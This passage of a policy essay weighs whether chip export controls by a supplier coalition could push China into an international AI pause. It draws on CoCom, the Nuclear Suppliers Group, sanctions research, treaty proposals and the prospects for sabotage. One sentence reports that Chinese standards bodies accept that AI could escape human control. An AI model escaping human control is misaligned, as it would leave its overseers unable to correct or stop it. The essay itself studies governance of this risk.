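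The evidence from before and after the American controls of October 2022 is less clear. China's main state fund for the chip industry raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The largest increase came after the controls, but the effort had begun eight years before them. In 2015 the government's industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set a target of 70 percent domestic content in core components and materials within ten years. TechInsights found that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had been shipping 7-nanometre chips since 2021, the year before the controls.

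The toolmakers' results are just as ambiguous. Domestic companies' share of the chipmaking tools sold in China has roughly tripled since 2021. But Naura, the largest of them, was growing at least as fast before the controls. Its annual reports show that revenue grew about 54 percent a year from 2019 to 2021 and 46 percent a year over the next three years. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the United States had already restricted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, which gave Chinese chipmakers an early warning.

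Beijing's restrictions on chips it could buy are better evidence that it wanted self-reliance regardless of the controls. In 2025 it barred China's biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, and in 2026 it kept most of the licensed H200s out of the mainland. Lack of access to foreign chips therefore can't be its only reason for developing its own. The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more than the aims of their government. When the November rule came out, SMIC's shares rose by as much as 9 percent as investors bet on more demand for Chinese chips.

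Nexperia's Chinese operation is a small example of how fast a company can adapt. Its Dutch headquarters stopped sending it wafers in October 2025. By March it was making several types of chip from larger wafers, which Nexperia does not use in Europe, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia dispute deepens as China unit launches independent chip production* (2026). In September the Chinese operation's head said it had gradually rebuilt its supply chain. Its chips are among the simplest on the market, so the example is weak evidence about lithography machines.

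Chinese retaliation has the same weakness, because it pushes its targets to rely less on China. Wingtech's chairwoman told The Business Times (*Europe and China's feud over chips is reaching a breaking point*) that Nexperia's Dutch side was spending about $300 million to put 90 percent of its capacity outside China. After China held up rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to 60 percent over the following decade.

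The self-reliance argument matters less for a pause than its supporters suggest. Suppose a complete cut-off from January 2027 did make China self-sufficient by January 2032. China would then have about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, and if its factories began making 6 million a year, it would have about 27 million by 2037. If the coalition waited until 2032 to cut China off, and Chinese factories reached the same output, the total in 2037 would be 34 million. The earlier cut-off leaves China with fewer chips because the tools and parts it could otherwise buy would add computing power immediately.

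The coalition would lose influence, however, if continued sales would have kept China dependent for longer. By 2032 it would have little left to withhold or offer. Governments planning a five-year pause could accept that loss, but it would be serious for the halt Scher and colleagues want, which might last decades.

### What earlier supplier groups achieved

The precedent with the most similar membership is CoCom, the committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc from around 1950 to 1994. It was not based on a treaty, and any member could veto its decisions. The controls covered semiconductors and many other goods. The Soviet computer industry fell years behind and turned to copying IBM's designs, though central planning was much of the reason.

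Companies also broke CoCom's rules. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which American officials said helped the Soviet navy make quieter propellers. Outside CoCom, in 1982, the Reagan administration tried to apply American controls to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan gave up within five months. CoCom shows that allies can keep controls in place for decades. But its members wanted a technological lead, which a few violations would not destroy, and they never used CoCom to make Moscow stop one of its own programmes.

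The Nuclear Suppliers Group's aim was closer to that of a pause. Seven states founded it after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The founders included the Soviet Union, which also wanted fewer nuclear powers. The group coordinates exports of nuclear goods and supports the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

According to If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without signing it and North Korea did so after leaving. Pakistan needed about a decade to enrich uranium for a weapon, and bought many of the parts from European companies. The chip coalition would have fewer sellers to control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier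 AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three. But no state that the group tried to stop had an industry the size of China's.

Japan and South Korea would both belong to the coalition, but in 2019 Japan limited exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips, during a quarrel over compensation for wartime forced labour. No major Korean chip factory is known to have stopped. The South Korean government complained to the World Trade Organization, paid for local production and threatened to end an intelligence-sharing pact. Korean imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches wafers, fell by more than 80 percent in two years. Japan lifted the limits in 2023, nearly four years after imposing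 them, when a new South Korean president proposed to settle the claims with Korean money. His election probably did more to bring about this concession than the shortage of chemicals.

### When pressure changes a government's policy

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) explains the source of the coalition's power. Much of the world's trade, finance and data passes through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can spy on others or cut them off. The paper's main examples are the internet and SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions. The theory explains who can apply pressure and why the targets then look for a way around the hub, but it does not predict that they will give in.

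Research suggests that sanctions usually don't make their targets concede. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues judged in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) that sanctions had contributed to at least partial success in 34 percent of about 200 episodes since the First World War. Modest demands succeeded about half the time, and demands for major policy changes about 30 percent of the time. Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five. He argued that in many of the others, military force had decided the outcome or the target had never really conceded.

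Whether a state concedes also depends on its relations with the state making the demand. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Daniel Drezner argues that governments are quickest to sanction their adversaries, but that adversaries concede less because they expect further conflicts and don't want to look weak in them. On this theory, G42 could give up Huawei for American chips because the UAE expected to remain Washington's partner, whereas China expects to remain its rival. A pause would also demand a lot of China, which would have to give up a technology that Beijing and Washington both consider central to their security. Denial alone therefore probably has well below a 30 percent chance of persuading Beijing.

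Drezner and others have also found that threats often work better than sanctions already in force, because governments that are willing to give in tend to do so early. A warning from the coalition would give Beijing time to agree before the cut-off, but also time to stockpile. Suspending shipments to prevent stockpiling would make the threat look more like an attack.

### Chips in return for compliance

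An offer might persuade a government that would resist a threat. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States would regulate their own frontier developers, and an international agency would check that they did. Only states that passed could import advanced chips in large quantities, and those that failed would regain access once they came back into compliance.

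Belfield would introduce the scheme in four phases. Suppliers would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. They would then track each transfer and submit to random audits. Later chips would contain security features, such as location checks. Only in the final phase would suppliers withhold chips from states outside the scheme.

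Belfield expects critics to object that the scheme encourages smuggling and domestic production, divides the world into states that are allowed chips and states that are not, and antagonises China. Belfield replies to the last objection that existing controls already deny China advanced chips, whereas the agreement would give it a way to earn them. Belfield also thinks the supplier states would keep their leverage because chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile. That argument is weaker during a pause, because old chips remain useful when the leading developers have stopped training larger models.

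Article VI of the MIRI draft contains a similar offer, since it bans chip sales to non-members. Scher and colleagues say states would have an incentive to join because members could have chips without facing a "protective response" from other states. The council could also cap yearly world chip production so that no member builds up enough spare capacity to leave and race ahead.

Neither proposal solves the problem of what to offer China. Finished chips are the safest offer the coalition could make, but Beijing has been rejecting them. It would probably value lithography machines and memory tools more, but those would help it do without the coalition. Under the MIRI draft, the United States could still veto every machine after China joined.

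As a compromise, the coalition could supply machines to Chinese factories that accept permanent inspectors, and send spare parts in small batches. China would get a larger chip industry for phones, cars and permitted AI, and the coalition could stop sending parts if the inspectors had to leave. If the MATCH Act became law, though, a US president might have to ask Congress for an exception before making the offer.

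### Whether Beijing would believe it

Chinese officials have reason to suspect that a pause is another way to hold their country back. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down and asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (Reuters, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power (WYSO, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

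Much of what Americans say about AI supports the suspicion. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and credits export controls with protecting their lead in computing power. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead, partly to gain leverage in international negotiations. In September, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins".

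American promises also have a poor record. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and international inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions. Chinese negotiators would want terms that the next president could not cancel so easily.

Beijing has not ruled out cooperation. China Daily, the Communist Party's English-language newspaper, complained that a safety framework without China "is not quite global", but argued that the two countries should cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone. The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* adds that Chinese standards bodies accept that AI could escape human control. State media write to persuade, but the newspaper objected to China's exclusion from the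 talks, which the coalition could end.

The supplier states' offer would be much more believable if they also restrained their own AI development. If American companies had stopped their largest training runs and let Chinese inspectors confirm it, Beijing could no longer say that the pause applied only to China. Otherwise, the demand for a pause would be hard to distinguish from existing export controls.

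Even if inspectors verified that American companies had paused training, China could reasonably fear that they would restart. Those companies own at least 12 million H100-equivalents, about five times China's whole stock, and could resume training within days. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. China would therefore probably ask for limits on the chips as well as on their use. The United States could put its largest data centres under joint monitoring, stop expanding them, or fit equipment that lets inspectors shut them down. It might also lift its controls in steps, each in return for a Chinese step that inspectors could verify, so that neither side had to make all its concessions at once on trust.

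These concessions would take years to negotiate from the two governments' present positions. Their officials were due to hold their first dialogue on AI safety only in November 2026, days after the United States had tightened its controls again.

### Sabotage and force

Some proposals go beyond trade restrictions if denying chips fails. Article XII of the If Anyone Builds It treaty would let members take "Protective Actions" against any state, including a non-member, if credible evidence showed it was trying to build superintelligence. These actions, which include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, would be a last resort, taken after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council unless time was short. The draft justifies them as self-defence under the UN Charter, though many lawyers would dispute a right to strike before an attack is imminent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*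 (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

Sabotage has delayed weapons programmes without ending them. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them within about a year. China has more data centres than Iran had enrichment sites, and it could retaliate against American data centres or Taiwan. Bombing China's data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. Sabotage or bombing would also make agreement much less likely, because an agreement would require Beijing to admit inspectors from the states that had just attacked it.
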